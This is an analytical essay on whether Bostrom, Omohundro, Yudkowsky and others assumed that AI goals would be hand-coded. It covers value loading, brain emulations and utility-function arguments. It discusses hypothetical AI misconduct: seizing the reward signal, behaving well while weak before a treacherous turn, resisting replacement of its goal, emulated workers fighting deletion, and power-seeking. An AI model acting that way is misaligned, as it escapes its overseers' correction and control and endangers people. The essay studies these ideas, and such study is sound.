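The 2003 paper also supports the textual claim more directly. Bostrom wrote that it would be up to a superintelligence's designers "to specify its original motivations", and he advised them to make its top goal explicit. He reasoned that a machine whose top goal is X won't choose to replace it with Y, because that would make X less likely. People have competing drives and may have no top goal, so the argument needn't apply to them. But he thought a machine with a clearly identified friendly goal would stay friendly, and that this was a good reason to give it one.

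That is a recommendation, and the argument applies only if the machine has such a goal structure. He also thought designers wouldn't always have to define the goal in detail. They could ask the superintelligence to estimate how they would have judged each outcome after thinking about it for a very long time. So in 2003 he expected designers to choose the top goal, but not necessarily to write out everything it contained.

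Bostrom thought somebody might build a machine with a goal as pointless as making paperclips, such as calculating the digits of pi. *Paperclip maximizer* (2022), a summary of the thought experiment, gives the usual defence that paperclips are only an illustration because nobody is likely to build such a machine. That is fair about paperclips, but Bostrom argued that a programmer who only wanted to get an AI working quickly would choose a similarly pointless goal because it is "easier for humans to code and easier for an AI to learn". His reason covers both writing a goal and training one.

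### Goals that backfire

Bostrom uses the term "perverse instantiation" for cases where a superintelligence satisfies its final goal in a way that violates the intentions of the programmers who defined it. If the goal is to make people smile, the machine paralyses their faces into permanent smiles. If the programmers forbid it to interfere directly with facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If they ask it to make people happy, it puts electrodes in their pleasure centres or, more efficiently, copies their minds into a computer and replays one minute of bliss forever. An AI whose goal is to avoid a bad conscience removes the part of itself that produces guilt.

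Bostrom expressed all these goals as short English sentences, which makes the machine look like something that takes orders. But he knew this skipped a step, and wrote that programmers would have to represent happiness inside an AI before they could give it the goal of making people happy. He called this a difficult problem, postponed it to a later chapter, and asked readers to suppose that the programmers "can somehow" manage it. Duncan Sabien says critics mistake this kind of concession for a forecast.

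In another example on the list, from machine learning, the AI's goal is to maximize its future reward, and its trainers hope to steer it by rewarding good behaviour. Once it is powerful enough, it seizes the reward mechanism and sets the signal to maximum, which Bostrom calls wireheading. He assumes, as Russell later did, that a machine trained by reward will have the reward itself as its goal.

He also argued that a modest goal might not help. Suppose an AI has to make exactly one million paperclips. It makes them, but thinks there is a one in a billion chance that it has miscounted. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, stopping now has an expected utility of $1 - 10^{-9}$. Another count that halves the chance of error has an expected utility of $1 - 5 \times 10^{-10}$. That is slightly higher, and nothing in the goal counts against the extra work. So the AI counts again, and may build an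 unlimited number of computers to check its reasoning. (In *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), the number of paperclips was 32.)

This example depends heavily on how the machine makes decisions. It must compare its options by expected utility, even when they differ only in the tenth decimal place, and its goal must not penalize effort. A network that learned to favor paperclips in training might meet neither condition. Bostrom himself allowed for exceptions, such as a goal that penalizes large effects on the world.

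### Machines that learn and machines that evolve

In his chapter on how people might build a superintelligence, however, Bostrom wrote that it now seemed clear that the ability to learn would be "an integral feature of the core design" of any generally intelligent system, and couldn't be added as an afterthought. He observed that early GOFAI systems had mostly neglected learning, uncertainty and concept formation.

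Bostrom quoted Turing's proposal for a "child machine", which would have a fairly fixed design and get most of its content from experience. He contrasted it with a seed AI, which would also improve its own design, at first by trial and error or with help from its programmers, and later by understanding how it worked. He didn't specify in either description where the goal comes from, but a machine that learns most of its content is not the old-fashioned program that critics have in mind.

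Bostrom took evolutionary search seriously enough to estimate how much computing power it would need. Simulating a billion years of nervous-system evolution in one year would take between $10^{31}$ and $10^{44}$ operations per second, and the fastest supercomputer of 2013 managed about $3.4 \times 10^{16}$. If computers became ten times faster every 6.7 years, the rate he gave for ordinary machines, they would take about 97 years to reach even the bottom of that range. But a search aimed at intelligence could avoid much of nature's waste, such as selection for better immune systems. He couldn't say whether this would save five orders of magnitude or 25. With a saving of 25, computers would meet even the highest estimate within 20 years. He therefore treated evolutionary search as a possible route to AI, but didn't predict that anyone would use it.

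In both the 2012 paper and the book, Bostrom gave three grounds for predicting what a superintelligence would want. If its designers can engineer its goal system so that it stably pursues the goal they set, we can predict that it will do so. If it is a copy of a human mind, it may inherit that person's motives. And whatever its final goal, it will have predictable intermediate aims because of instrumental convergence. Bostrom wrote that we could use this last ground to predict something about a superintelligence even if we knew "virtually nothing" about its final goals.

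A hand-written goal falls under the first of these, and Bostrom made that prediction conditional on the designers' success. He warned in a footnote that his orthogonality thesis was about which combinations of goal and intelligence are possible. It didn't mean that it would be easy to give a machine a chosen goal, even for people who knew how to make it intelligent.

None of the grounds for prediction on the list is specific to training. The machine's goal is predictable from its design if training works as intended. If training produces some other goal, the only ground left is instrumental convergence, and we can't identify the goal from that.

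### How to load a value

Bostrom uses "value loading" to mean getting an intended goal into a machine by any method. He considers seven methods in the book, not counting the adjustment of copied brains.

Critics say Bostrom assumed explicit representation, the method in which programmers write out a complete utility function for the machine to maximize. If they want the machine to promote happiness, they have to define happiness, because no programming language has a built-in term for it. A definition such as "enjoyment of the potentialities inherent in our human nature" only replaces one undefined phrase with another. The definition has to end in terms the computer can handle, such as mathematical operators and the contents of memory registers. Bostrom compared this task to vision, which feels effortless because people don't notice how much computation their brains do.

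Bostrom wrote that hand-coding a complete representation of a plausible human value, for a superintelligence that operates on its own without a set task, "appears to be hopelessly out of reach". People often quote the phrase without these conditions. He thought hand-coding might work for an extraordinarily simple goal, such as calculating pi, and that it might hold promise for motives that keep a machine's activities small. The passage shows that he didn't expect anyone to succeed in writing human values into a machine, but he may still have expected people to try. He also describes a hurried programmer who hand-codes a pointless goal because it is easy.

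In evolutionary selection, people write only the test for survival, and the goal is whatever the survivors happen to have. Bostrom called this "less promising", mainly because a survivor may pass the test in a way the designers never intended.

His best example is a real experiment in which researchers used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal. The search tested each design physically on a reconfigurable board. The researchers had left out capacitors, which seemed indispensable, but the search still found a circuit that produced the signal. When the researchers first examined it, they concluded that it "should not work". They later found that the circuit was using the tracks on the board as an aerial. It picked up signals from personal computers elsewhere in the laboratory and amplified them.

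The circuit passed the formal test because it produced the right signal. The researchers wanted a circuit that generated the signal itself, but they got a radio receiver, which would presumably stop producing the signal in a room without computers. The circuit had no goal, so this isn't an example of a machine with the wrong goal. But if engineers selected artificial minds by a test of kindness, the success of the selected minds might likewise depend on some accident of the test.

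Bostrom wrote that people could avoid this risk if the test captured every dimension of what they want, though writing such a test is the same problem again. This assumes that only the test can be at fault. The coin-seeking game agent was scored correctly and still learned to run to the right, so a correct test might not be enough. Bostrom had given another reason for doubt four chapters earlier, when he described what he called the treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well while it is weak because it expects to get more of what it wants later. Such an AI could pass a perfect test of behaviour. He also objected to evolution on ethical grounds, because breeding humanlike minds by trial and error might create and destroy a vast number of beings that can suffer.

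Bostrom was no more hopeful about reinforcement learning. He argued that a program that learns backgammon by reward gets better at judging which positions are useful but acquires no new final values. In his view, its final goal, insofar as it has one, is always to maximize reward. People decide what earns the reward, but a sufficiently intelligent machine would probably wirehead. He thought reinforcement learning might still have a place in a safe AI if it were subordinate to a motivation system that worked on some other principle. His account leaves out the possibility that training by reward gives a machine a goal other than reward, as seems to have happened with the coin agent.

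Bostrom came closer to that idea when he discussed associative value accretion, the gradual acquisition of values from experience. A newly hatched chick comes to want to stay near a suitable moving object that it sees on its first day. Its genes supply the disposition, but the object depends on what passes by. People may acquire much of what they value in a similar but more complicated way. An engineer could try to build a comparable mechanism into an AI and let its surroundings fill in the values, so that nobody would write the final goal. But Bostrom warned that if the mechanism were a poor copy of the human one, the AI might generalize differently from people and so acquire "unintended final goals". He was describing how a learned goal could go wrong, five years before the paper by Hubinger and colleagues.

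In motivational scaffolding, programmers write a simple temporary goal for a young AI and hold back its abilities while it develops better concepts. They then use those concepts to install the goal they really want. The AI may resist, because the temporary goal is its real goal until it is replaced. To prevent this, the programmers could make accepting their changes part of the temporary goal. Bostrom thought the approach might hold "considerable promise", but that it was too early to tell.

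The method he liked best was value learning. He imagined an agent that has to realize whatever values somebody has described in a sealed envelope. Its final goal never changes. What changes is its opinion about what the envelope contains, and it acts on its best guess while it tries to find out more. In simplified form, it chooses the action $a$ that maximizes

$$\sum_U P(U \text{ is in the envelope}) \, U(a),$$

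where each $U$ is a utility function that might be in there. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that the letter is about human welfare and gives a 1% chance to the digits of pi. If turning the planet into computers scores −1,000 by the first standard and +10,000 by the second, its expected value is −890, so the agent leaves the planet alone. If the chance of pi rises to 10%, the expected value becomes +100 and the agent goes ahead. Bostrom's own description includes the condition that the agent think human welfare likely enough.

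People write a rule that picks out the values instead of writing the values themselves, but Bostrom didn't know how to write that rule. If the rule refers to values written in a letter without fixing a date, the agent could replace the letter with one that is easier to satisfy. In reality, he said, the AI would probably have to infer the values from something like human brains. He called value learning a research programme, not an available technique. He returned to the problem that December in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (Bostrom, 2014), which looks for easier and less ideal methods in case the best ones prove too hard. The "Hail Mary" is an AI that tries to do what superintelligences elsewhere in the universe would want, in the hope that some of them share human values.

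His last method, institution design, would build an intelligent system out of many smaller agents and shape its behaviour through how they were organized. Some agents could try out an upgrade while unmodified ones checked whether it had corrupted them. Alternatively, each layer of agents could have a layer of supervisors half its size, so a thousand workers would need 500 supervisors, who would need 250 of their own. Since $\tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac18 + \dots = 1$, the supervisors would at most double the number of agents. The system as a whole might then act on a goal that nobody wrote for it, although people would design the institution and perhaps the motives of its members. Bostrom thought this method deserved more work but couldn't say whether it would make a system safer.

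### Where the variety disappears

Bostrom sets out his central argument before he reaches any of these methods. The first superintelligence might gain enough of a lead to shape the future alone. The orthogonality thesis implies that it needn't share any human values. Instrumental convergence implies that it would probably want unlimited resources and have reason to remove threats, and people are both resources and threats. He concludes that human extinction could easily follow.

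Bostrom doesn't say in any of these premises who wrote the goal. His reason for thinking it would be a bad one is that it is "technically a lot easier" to build a machine that cares only about pi than one that cares about human welfare. Without special effort, the first superintelligence might therefore have a "random or reductionistic" goal. A random goal could be one that nobody chose. But Bostrom starts with a powerful machine that already has its goal, and asks what it would do to pursue it. He introduces evolved and gradually acquired goals four chapters later, mostly as possible remedies, and rarely uses them to explain how the catastrophe might begin.

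Near the end of his discussion of limited goals, Bostrom also states openly that he has been assuming a superintelligence that maximizes expected utility, with a utility function that expresses its final goal. Drexler's complaint about the rational, utility-directed agent therefore fits this part of the book well. Calling the final goal "fixed" would be slightly too strong, since Bostrom lists several reasons why an agent might change it, for instance to convince others that it will keep a bargain, but he treats these as exceptions.

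Bostrom's pages about search are the main place where an unwritten goal causes the trouble. He imagined software that has to solve some problem and first plans how to conduct its search. If it is clever enough, it may arrive at a plan that begins with acquiring more computers and eliminating anybody who might interrupt. The software then behaves like an agent, though nobody asked for one. He concluded that it might be safer to "create agents on purpose", with values clearly separated from beliefs, so that people could inspect the values in "a known place". This is good evidence for the research claim, because he saw that goals could arise without anyone writing them and took it as a reason to work on machines with explicit ones. He had given much the same advice in 2003, for a different reason.

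Sympathetic readers understood value loading broadly. In Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), Yudkowsky described it as constructing superintelligences that want good outcomes and did not mention writing the goal in code. *Superintelligence 20*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, describes explicit representation as "hand-code desirable values" and lists it as one method among several.

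Other readers think Bostrom relied more on the idea of hand-written goals than the list suggests. They point to his answer to the objection that a superintelligence would know what people meant. He wrote that it may well know, but that its aim is people's happiness and it has no final goal of doing "what the programmers meant when they wrote the code". These critics take "code" to mean lines in a programming language, and they think he expected a good concept of happiness to exist only in a machine already too powerful to correct. Language models seem to be evidence against that expectation, and against Bensinger's premise about the order of events. Defenders reply, much as Bensinger did, that Bostrom plainly says the machine would understand, but doubted whether anyone could make it care.

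As the critics say, Bostrom wrote that the right motivation should ideally go into a young AI before it can fully represent human concepts. But motivational scaffolding reverses that order, since the programmers wait for the AI to develop good concepts and then build its final goal out of them. He warned against using this plan as an excuse to put off the hard work. Companies follow roughly the same sequence when they first train a language model to predict text and then train it to behave well, except that they have no written interim goal to remove between the two stages.

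## Goals in brain emulations and brain-inspired AI

Bostrom's chapter on giving a machine the right goal also covers whole brain emulations. An emulation would be a copy of somebody's brain, so it would already want things when it was switched on, without anyone having written its goals. Several classical authors thought emulations might arrive before other advanced AI, and they discussed what emulations would want and how that might change.

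### Copying somebody who already wants things

Bostrom described the procedure for emulating a brain in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, a 2014 article in The Conversation. Technicians would freeze a brain, slice it thinly and pass the slices under microscopes. Software would trace the connections between neurons, and programmers would combine this map with models of how each type of neuron works. He thought this would take very sophisticated technology but "no new deep theoretical breakthrough". Engineers could therefore copy a woman's love for her children without knowing what in her brain makes her love them.

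Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) is a technical roadmap for brain emulation. It followed a 2007 workshop in Oxford where experts on neuroscience, scanning and computing discussed what it would take to make emulation feasible. According to the roadmap, the workshop avoided social consequences and philosophical issues. The roadmap is therefore good evidence that Bostrom took this kind of AI seriously six years before *Superintelligence*, but the evidence on what goals emulations would have comes from other sources.

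In an article on the prospect of an intelligence explosion, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) distinguished AI that extends or copies human beings from AI that people design from scratch. He expected emulations to have the same basic values as the people they came from, though their other values might change with their circumstances. For example, if everybody values self-preservation, emulations might come to value emulations more highly than biological people do.

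Chalmers knew that copies of human minds would inherit human faults, but he thought these were at least faults "that we understand well". His first maxim for handling an intelligence explosion was to build human-based AI first, if possible.

Bostrom used the term "augmentation" for the general strategy of starting with a system whose motives are already acceptable and making it more intelligent. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 6* (2014), a summary of that part of his book, lists augmentation as one of four ways to select a machine's motives. Only one of the four, direct specification, requires people to spell out the rules or goals themselves.

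### How a copy could come to want something else

An emulation made from an inaccurate scan could have different motives from the person scanned. Bostrom thought a good enough emulation might keep all of someone's beliefs, desires and personality, but he expected cruder technology to come first and produce "a distorted human-ish mind". *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to his chapter on the order in which technologies arrive, raises the related worry that a copy might need to be more accurate to keep human values than to do useful work. A company that wanted an accountant might stop improving the scan once the accounts came out right, and the accounts would not show whether the copy still cared if its clients went bankrupt.

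Editing could do more damage. A reader commenting on *Superintelligence 22*, another guide in the series, pointed out that brains evolved to withstand the problems animals usually face, such as ageing or internal bleeding, but not someone directly changing any part of them. The reader suggested that tampering with the virtual adrenal glands, for example, could have unpredictable effects.

Bostrom considered deliberately editing an emulation's motives with the digital equivalent of psychoactive drugs. He left open whether this could be precise enough to keep the emulation safe as it became superintelligent. *Superintelligence 22* questions whether the technique belongs with his other value-loading methods, which try to rule out small errors in a goal that would be disastrous in unusual situations. A drug that makes somebody calmer or more trusting is much less precise. Anyone who could design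 a drug to replace a person's rough idea of human happiness with a better one would probably know enough about specifying values not to need the drug.

Even an accurate, unedited copy of a human brain might not stay safe. Chalmers warned that the right values in an early AI, "whether human-based or not", might not survive in its much more intelligent successors. In an emergency, a well-meaning emulation might have to build a powerful successor before it could get the successor's values right.

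### Obedient copies and productive ones

The longest early argument about the motives of emulations took place on blogs in November 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts, along with contributions from Carl Shulman. Robin Hanson, an economist, expected companies to race to build emulations and to start selling them when they became cheaper than human workers. The companies would cut corners to reduce the cost, checking each time that the copy stayed sane. They would choose people to scan mainly for their "sanity as bots and high-wage abilities", and the emulations would inherit whatever else those people cared about along with their skills.

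Shulman thought a government would take over any such project and choose people for loyalty. It could test copies in staged situations, inspect their software directly and destroy as many as it liked in the process. It could also regularly replace the survivors with saved versions to stop their values from drifting. Hanson doubted that copies would be so reliable. "Ever watch twins fight," he asked, "or ideologues fragment into factions?" He also thought it would take time to learn how to change human nature much.

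Shulman answered with a story about a programmer called Alice. Millions of copies of Alice work on Google's computers, earning just enough to pay for their hardware. Then a new programming language makes her skills obsolete, and copies of somebody called Bob can do the work more cheaply, so Google is about to stop running the Alices. If they have ordinary human motives, they may well fight back and try to take the owners' capital, with help from other copies who expect the same treatment. If their makers can control them so thoroughly that they accept deletion, somebody could use the same control to build an army of copies and conquer the world.

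Hanson thought Shulman was assuming a war. He said firms would adopt emulations for the same reason they adopt any cheaper technology, and that large differences in wealth don't normally lead the poor to exterminate the rich. He was right about most inequality, but most poor people, unlike these emulations, don't expect to die if they miss a rent payment. Shulman's argument is weaker in that it leaves out degrees of control. In *The Age of Em* (2016), a book-length version of his scenario, Hanson describes emulations who retire by running at a much slower speed, which costs far less. An Alice might accept such a retirement without being obedient enough for Shulman's army.

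Yudkowsky worried less about loyalty than about unintended changes. He pictured intelligent people who seemed nice at first "all slowly going insane in the same way". Because the emulations would be copies of the same brain, a flaw that took years to appear in one could appear in all of them. He also doubted that emulations would stay ordinary people for long, arguing that anyone who could make them a thousand times more efficient without driving them insane could also make them more intelligent.

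Two years later, in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) asked which motives would spread if nobody controlled the process. An employer could save a copy of an emulated worker who was rested and absorbed in a task, run it for under an hour, delete it and start again from the same saved state. A worker who minded being deleted would be much less useful. Shulman therefore expected competition to favour "superorganisms", groups of related copies whose members willingly sacrifice themselves for shared aims.

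Employers could also try different teaching methods on thousands or millions of copies, or alter the software to mimic the effects of drugs and brain surgery. Most of the altered copies would be impaired or mentally ill, but employers could delete those and build the next generation from the best.

Suppose the hardware for one copy costs $100 a day and an ordinary copy earns $100 a day. An experiment produces a copy that earns $105 because it no longer misses its friends. Its owner makes more of them, they compete for hardware, and the rent rises towards $105, which copies that still miss their friends can't pay. The change spreads through the population even if no one, including the owner, wanted a world of workers without friends. Shulman warned that competition could force people to adopt alterations that raise productivity at the risk of insanity or changed values, and that the eventual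 population might seem worthless to earlier generations.

Shulman also gave an example of how such motives could matter in a war. Two powers can each destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's inhabitants. A 90% chance of death would strongly deter a population of individuals. A superorganism could replace its losses from saved copies, so it might attack. But copies with identical, stable values could also help enforce a treaty against this kind of competition, so Shulman hoped people would select and raise the first emulations to be benevolent.

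Selection here works much like the evolutionary search for a cleaning program, but it starts with a person and the criterion is success in the market.

### Why brain-inspired AI looked more dangerous

Neuromorphic AI borrows principles from the brain without copying any particular brain. In his article for The Conversation, Bostrom listed some principles that researchers already knew: the brain is a neural network, it learns through reinforcement, and it processes perceptions hierarchically. He thought somebody might "clobber together" an AI from these and perhaps a few more.

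Such a machine could learn as people do without caring about what people care about. Engineers who wanted it to recognize speech might copy the brain's method of learning but leave out the circuits that make another person's pain unpleasant, because the speech recognition worked without them. Cannell similarly worried that a badly designed learning machine might resemble a sociopath. The engineers also might not have designed a goal to replace the missing motives.

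In the article, Bostrom objected to neuromorphic AI mainly because people could build it without fully understanding it, which he compared to passing an exam by copying a classmate's answers. He preferred a mathematical approach that worked from first principles, because it would be more likely to force programmers to understand the machine, and he wanted them to be able to prove theorems about how it would behave. This preference supports the research claim because it directs safety work towards machines with an intelligible design, even though Bostrom saw that somebody might build neuromorphic AI first.

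An emulation could be just as opaque as neuromorphic AI, but people have long experience of how other people behave. They could use it to choose whom to scan and to notice when a copy was acting strangely. *Superintelligence 27* notes that this experience would be less useful for a modified emulation. It would be even less useful for a machine that was never a person.

Research on brain emulation might produce brain-inspired AI, which would be more dangerous than an emulation. Emulation researchers have to learn how neurons work and how the brain connects them, and they would probably simulate some of the brain's simpler parts long before a whole brain. Other engineers could use those discoveries immediately. Bostrom thought the research would probably "spill over into neuromorphic AI" before it yielded even a crude emulation.

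Anna Salamon and Luke Muehlhauser's report on a workshop held after the 2011 Singularity Summit also describes neuromorphic AI as likely to come first. In *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, a LessWrong discussion of the report, one commenter disagreed, arguing that simulating a neuron doesn't tell you how to build a mind, just as having a transistor doesn't tell you how to build an ordinary AI. Another replied that neurons, unlike transistors, have already evolved to produce intelligence, and that the brain is a working example of how to connect them. That is a good reason to expect neuromorphic AI to be easier than the transistor comparison suggests, but it doesn't show that building it would take less time than scanning a whole brain.

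Salamon, in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, reported an informal poll at a 2009 workshop in which the vast majority thought emulation would be a safer way to reach AGI. Fast copies of trusted people could, for instance, help to monitor the less humanlike machines that came later. But the best guess of the group at the 2011 workshop was that people shouldn't speed up emulation technology. The deciding reason was that this would probably bring superintelligence sooner and leave less time to prepare. The group put the chance of a good outcome at only about 14% if people built AI from scratch first, so it wasn't recommending that route either.

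Bostrom's assessment was also mixed, partly because people would probably still build other kinds of AI after emulations. *Superintelligence 27* calls this a second transition, with risks of its own. Suppose that going straight to AI carries a 30% risk of catastrophe. If emulations carry a 10% risk and reduce the later risk from AI to 20%, the total is $1 - 0.9 \times 0.8 = 28\%$, which is slightly better. If they reduce it only to 25%, the total is 32.5%, which is worse. Another problem was that people are often not very nice. One reader of the guide suggested considering elephants, which don't hunt or make war, and another replied that elephants kill hundreds of people a year.

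Companies have since built very capable AI from neural networks without emulating anyone's brain. These networks resemble the brain only loosely, and whether to call them neuromorphic is partly a matter of taste. But they are much closer to Bostrom's description of a neural network that works before its makers fully understand it than to the mathematical route he preferred.

### Inside or outside "the AI family"

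Not every classical author expected people to write the goals of every advanced machine. Bostrom, for example, counted brain emulation among the routes to superintelligence and never supposed that programmers would write a copied person's desires.

A critic can reply that the accusation was always about AI in a narrower sense, and that is true of Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2008 that emulations "are not part of the AI family" and grouped them with modified humans instead. Muehlhauser and Helm left emulations out of their 2012 paper altogether. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson called Shulman's paper an "auxiliary argument" to the Singularity Institute's main one, which was about a designed mind that rapidly becomes superintelligent.

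Some authors even described the other kind of AI as something people would build by hand. In 2008, Shulman asked Hanson what a huge workforce of fast emulations could invent, and gave "a superhuman initially hand-coded AI" as his example. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* contrasts copying a brain with "developing intelligent algorithms by hand". Both phrases describe how people would build the machine without specifying where its goals would come from, but they help explain why critics thought such writing assumed hand-programmed goals.

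Chalmers wrote in a footnote that discussions of value in AI tended to assume a mind whose goals are separate from its reasoning, and that it wasn't obvious that every AI, or even every human being, has such a mind. In another, he observed that the advice in Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* required a goal-based design, which the first AI might not have. He was sympathetic to the subject and recommended that document to his readers, so his comments are useful support for the research claim from outside the usual dispute. Chalmers discussed AI made by direct programming, learning and evolution. With the last two, he said, people could influence the machine's final values only indirectly, through its starting state, the algorithm and the process.

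Bostrom and Shulman applied part of the central misalignment argument to emulations. Shulman reports that Bostrom had warned of an emulation that repeatedly improves its own intelligence, takes over the world and imposes objectionable values on the future. Shulman argued in 2008 that an abusive group in control of emulations would have little selfish reason to spare everyone else once human labour was worth less than it cost to keep people alive and "other uses of their constituent atoms would have greater value". Bostrom later made a similar argument about a superintelligence that treats people as resources. In a 2010 talk at Oxford, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman applied one argument about competition among copies to both emulations and AI.

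But Bostrom expects a superintelligence to have a bad goal because a pointless goal is easier to build than a humane one, and that reason doesn't carry over to emulations. A copied person starts out with humane goals, or at least human ones, so the authors had to explain what would corrupt those goals, or why the wrong person would be in charge. Bostrom's reason might apply to neuromorphic AI, which wouldn't start with anyone's values. In his article, however, he attributes the danger of neuromorphic AI to its makers' lack of understanding and doesn't say what goals such a machine would have.

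## Utility functions as idealizations and as designs

The mathematics that the classical authors relied on supports using "utility function" only as a summary of an AI's choices. Some of their research, however, required a function that somebody builds into the machine, and a few texts shift from one use to the other.

### Reading utilities off choices

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about preferences between gambles. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, sets out a version with four conditions:

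- Completeness: given any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, then a gamble between A and C beats a certain B when the chance of A is high enough, and loses to B when that chance is low enough.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a 30% chance of A to a 30% chance of B when the other 70% leads to the same thing in both cases. The same goes for any other split.

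If an agent's preferences meet all four, there is a function $U$ such that the agent likes gamble $A$ at least as much as gamble $B$ exactly when

$$\sum_o P_A(o)\,U(o) \;\ge\; \sum_o P_B(o)\,U(o),$$

where $P_A(o)$ is the chance that $A$ leads to outcome $o$.

An observer can work out such a function for the office-cleaning robot by offering it choices. The observer assigns a clean office the value 1 and a dirty one the value 0, then lets the robot choose between a half-clean office for certain and a gamble that ends in a clean office with probability $p$ and a dirty one otherwise. If the robot takes the gamble whenever $p$ is above 0.7 and refuses it whenever $p$ is below 0.7, a half-clean office has the value 0.7. The scale is arbitrary. If a dirty office had the value 10 and a clean one 30, a half-clean one would have the value 24, and the robot's choices would be the same.

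These numbers summarize what the robot chooses, so finding them doesn't require looking inside it. A planner, a trained network or an enormous table of ready-made answers could all produce the same choices. One commenter in *Could utility functions be for narrow AI only* explained that the function exists "somewhere in the rather vast space of mathematical functions", which doesn't mean the AI knows it or can calculate it.

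The theorem also does not show that an AI will meet the four conditions. The classical authors relied on a different argument for that, about what happens to agents that do not meet them.

### Three swaps and three units poorer

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) starts with an agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No utility function can represent these preferences, because it would have to satisfy $U(A) > U(B) > U(C) > U(A)$.

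Suppose the agent has A and will pay 1 unit to swap anything for something it prefers. A trader offers it C in exchange for A and 1 unit, and it accepts because it prefers C to A. It then pays 1 unit to swap C for B, and another to swap B for A. It now has A again and is 3 units poorer, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

Circular preferences can cause losses even without a trader to exploit them. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, imagined somebody who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. This person keeps driving around the three cities, wasting time and energy.

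The argument assumes that the agent would rather have kept its 3 units and that it keeps accepting offers. An agent with a good memory might notice that the third swap returns it to where it started, and refuse. Refusing would stop the loss without giving the agent a utility function. The example also supports only transitivity, so the other three conditions need separate arguments.

### Omohundro's buried goals

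*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), put online in November 2007, is the paper that most influenced later writing on instrumental convergence. In it, Omohundro argued that certain tendencies will appear in sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design" unless something counteracts them. When he presented the paper in March 2008, he said he didn't care whether the system used neural nets, production systems (programs made of if-then rules), theorem provers or genetic algorithms. He thought they would all face the same pressures.

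Omohundro also didn't assume that engineers would write the goal down clearly. He said they might at first leave it "buried, encoded in an algorithm", but he expected the machine to work out what it was. A capable system has good reason to improve itself, because a better algorithm helps it for the rest of its existence. But a change that slightly altered its goal would also last, and would be a disaster by its present standards. To check a proposed change, the system has to know what its goal is.

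A machine with several goals also has to weigh them against each other. If a chess robot also plays checkers, it must decide how many games of one are worth a game of the other, and a utility function supplies the exchange rate. Because a money pump could exploit inconsistent preferences, the machine has a reason to make all its preferences consistent. Competitors and natural selection create pressure to fix only the inconsistencies that others already exploit. A machine that studies its own design can look for the rest, and Omohundro expected it to remove them all if that didn't take too many resources.

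So the explicit utility function comes at the end of this argument, which makes the paper poor evidence for the textual claim, at least about people writing the goal. The paper also limits what defenders can say, because Omohundro didn't use utility functions only to describe behaviour. He called it critical to have the function "explicitly represented", and he listed three unusual cases in which a system might change it. One case makes sense only if the function is stored in the machine, because the function takes up so much storage that the system deletes the parts it never expects to use.

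*AI prediction case study 5* identifies the weakest step in the argument. Inconsistent agents may be open to exploitation, but it doesn't follow that an AI will be driven to re-express its goals as a utility function. Some people know their preferences conflict and don't want to make them consistent.

A trained network would also have to identify its goal before it could write it down, and its makers face the same problem. A cleaning robot that had only ever seen dark dirt could describe its past behavior as either "remove dirt" or "remove dark patches". If it wrote down one of these and rebuilt itself around it, it would turn an accident of training into an explicit goal, which might not be the one its makers intended.

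Elsewhere Omohundro was closer to the picture that critics attack. In *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (October 2007), he complained that people write software badly, at about nine working lines per programmer per day, and proposed that machines write it instead. People would state the task and the hardware in a formal language, and the system would produce provably correct code. He knew of at least five groups, including his own, working on self-improving systems of this general kind. In a paper from the same period, he imagined a system that is given, in formal logic, the rules of chess and the goal of becoming a good player.

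Omohundro used "utility function" in both ways in the same Stanford talk. He first described a rational agent that calculates with such a function, and a minute later gave the theorem's weaker version, in which an agent only has to behave *as if* it did.

His advice on cheating also assumes a designer. A chess robot with the goal of making its win counter as large as possible will increase the counter directly. He said in 2008 that the problem goes away "if you formulate the utility function in terms of what you actually want". Engineers who train a network can't formulate its goal in either of these ways.

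By 2013 he was giving designers a larger part in the argument. *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational* (2013) describes a missile-defence system deciding which incoming missiles to shoot at. Inconsistent choices would be harmful, so designers "will be strongly motivated to build self-consistent systems". They could do this by writing a utility function or by training the system until its choices were consistent, and the passage doesn't specify which. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), the chess robot robs banks to get money for chess books and tutors. The example requires that the robot really want to play better chess, but not that anyone programmed that goal by hand.

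### Weights on paths through time

Yudkowsky made a broader version of the argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), written for Arbital. He asked what reason an AI would have to use expected utility, apart from its popularity among academics, and answered that an agent without consistent weights wastes things it wants.

A hospital illustrates this without any swaps. Suppose it spends $2 million on a treatment that saves one life and turns down another that would save a life for every $100,000. Moving the money would save 20 people instead of one. A hospital that has made every such improvement acts as if it put a single price on a life, even if its managers would be appalled to name one.

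In 2021 the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked Yudkowsky what he meant by utility and what a human's utility function would be about, in a conversation they later made public. Yudkowsky answered that he sees expected utility wherever something attaches "relative-planning-weights to paths through time". In his view, a person can do this without putting numbers on outcomes or even thinking about consequences in words. He considered the Apollo programme much deeper evidence for utility than anything in economics.

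Yudkowsky can't have meant a piece of code by "utility function" here, because nobody wrote one into the engineers who landed people on the moon. He was using the term descriptively, as his defenders say he does. The conversation is late evidence, but the 2017 essay makes the same kind of argument from decisions.

### Starting with unlimited computing power

MIRI, however, also treated utility functions as something to design. Nate Soares defended the institute's approach in 2015, soon after he became its head. He argued that if researchers can't say how to solve a problem even with unlimited computing power, they are still confused about the problem.

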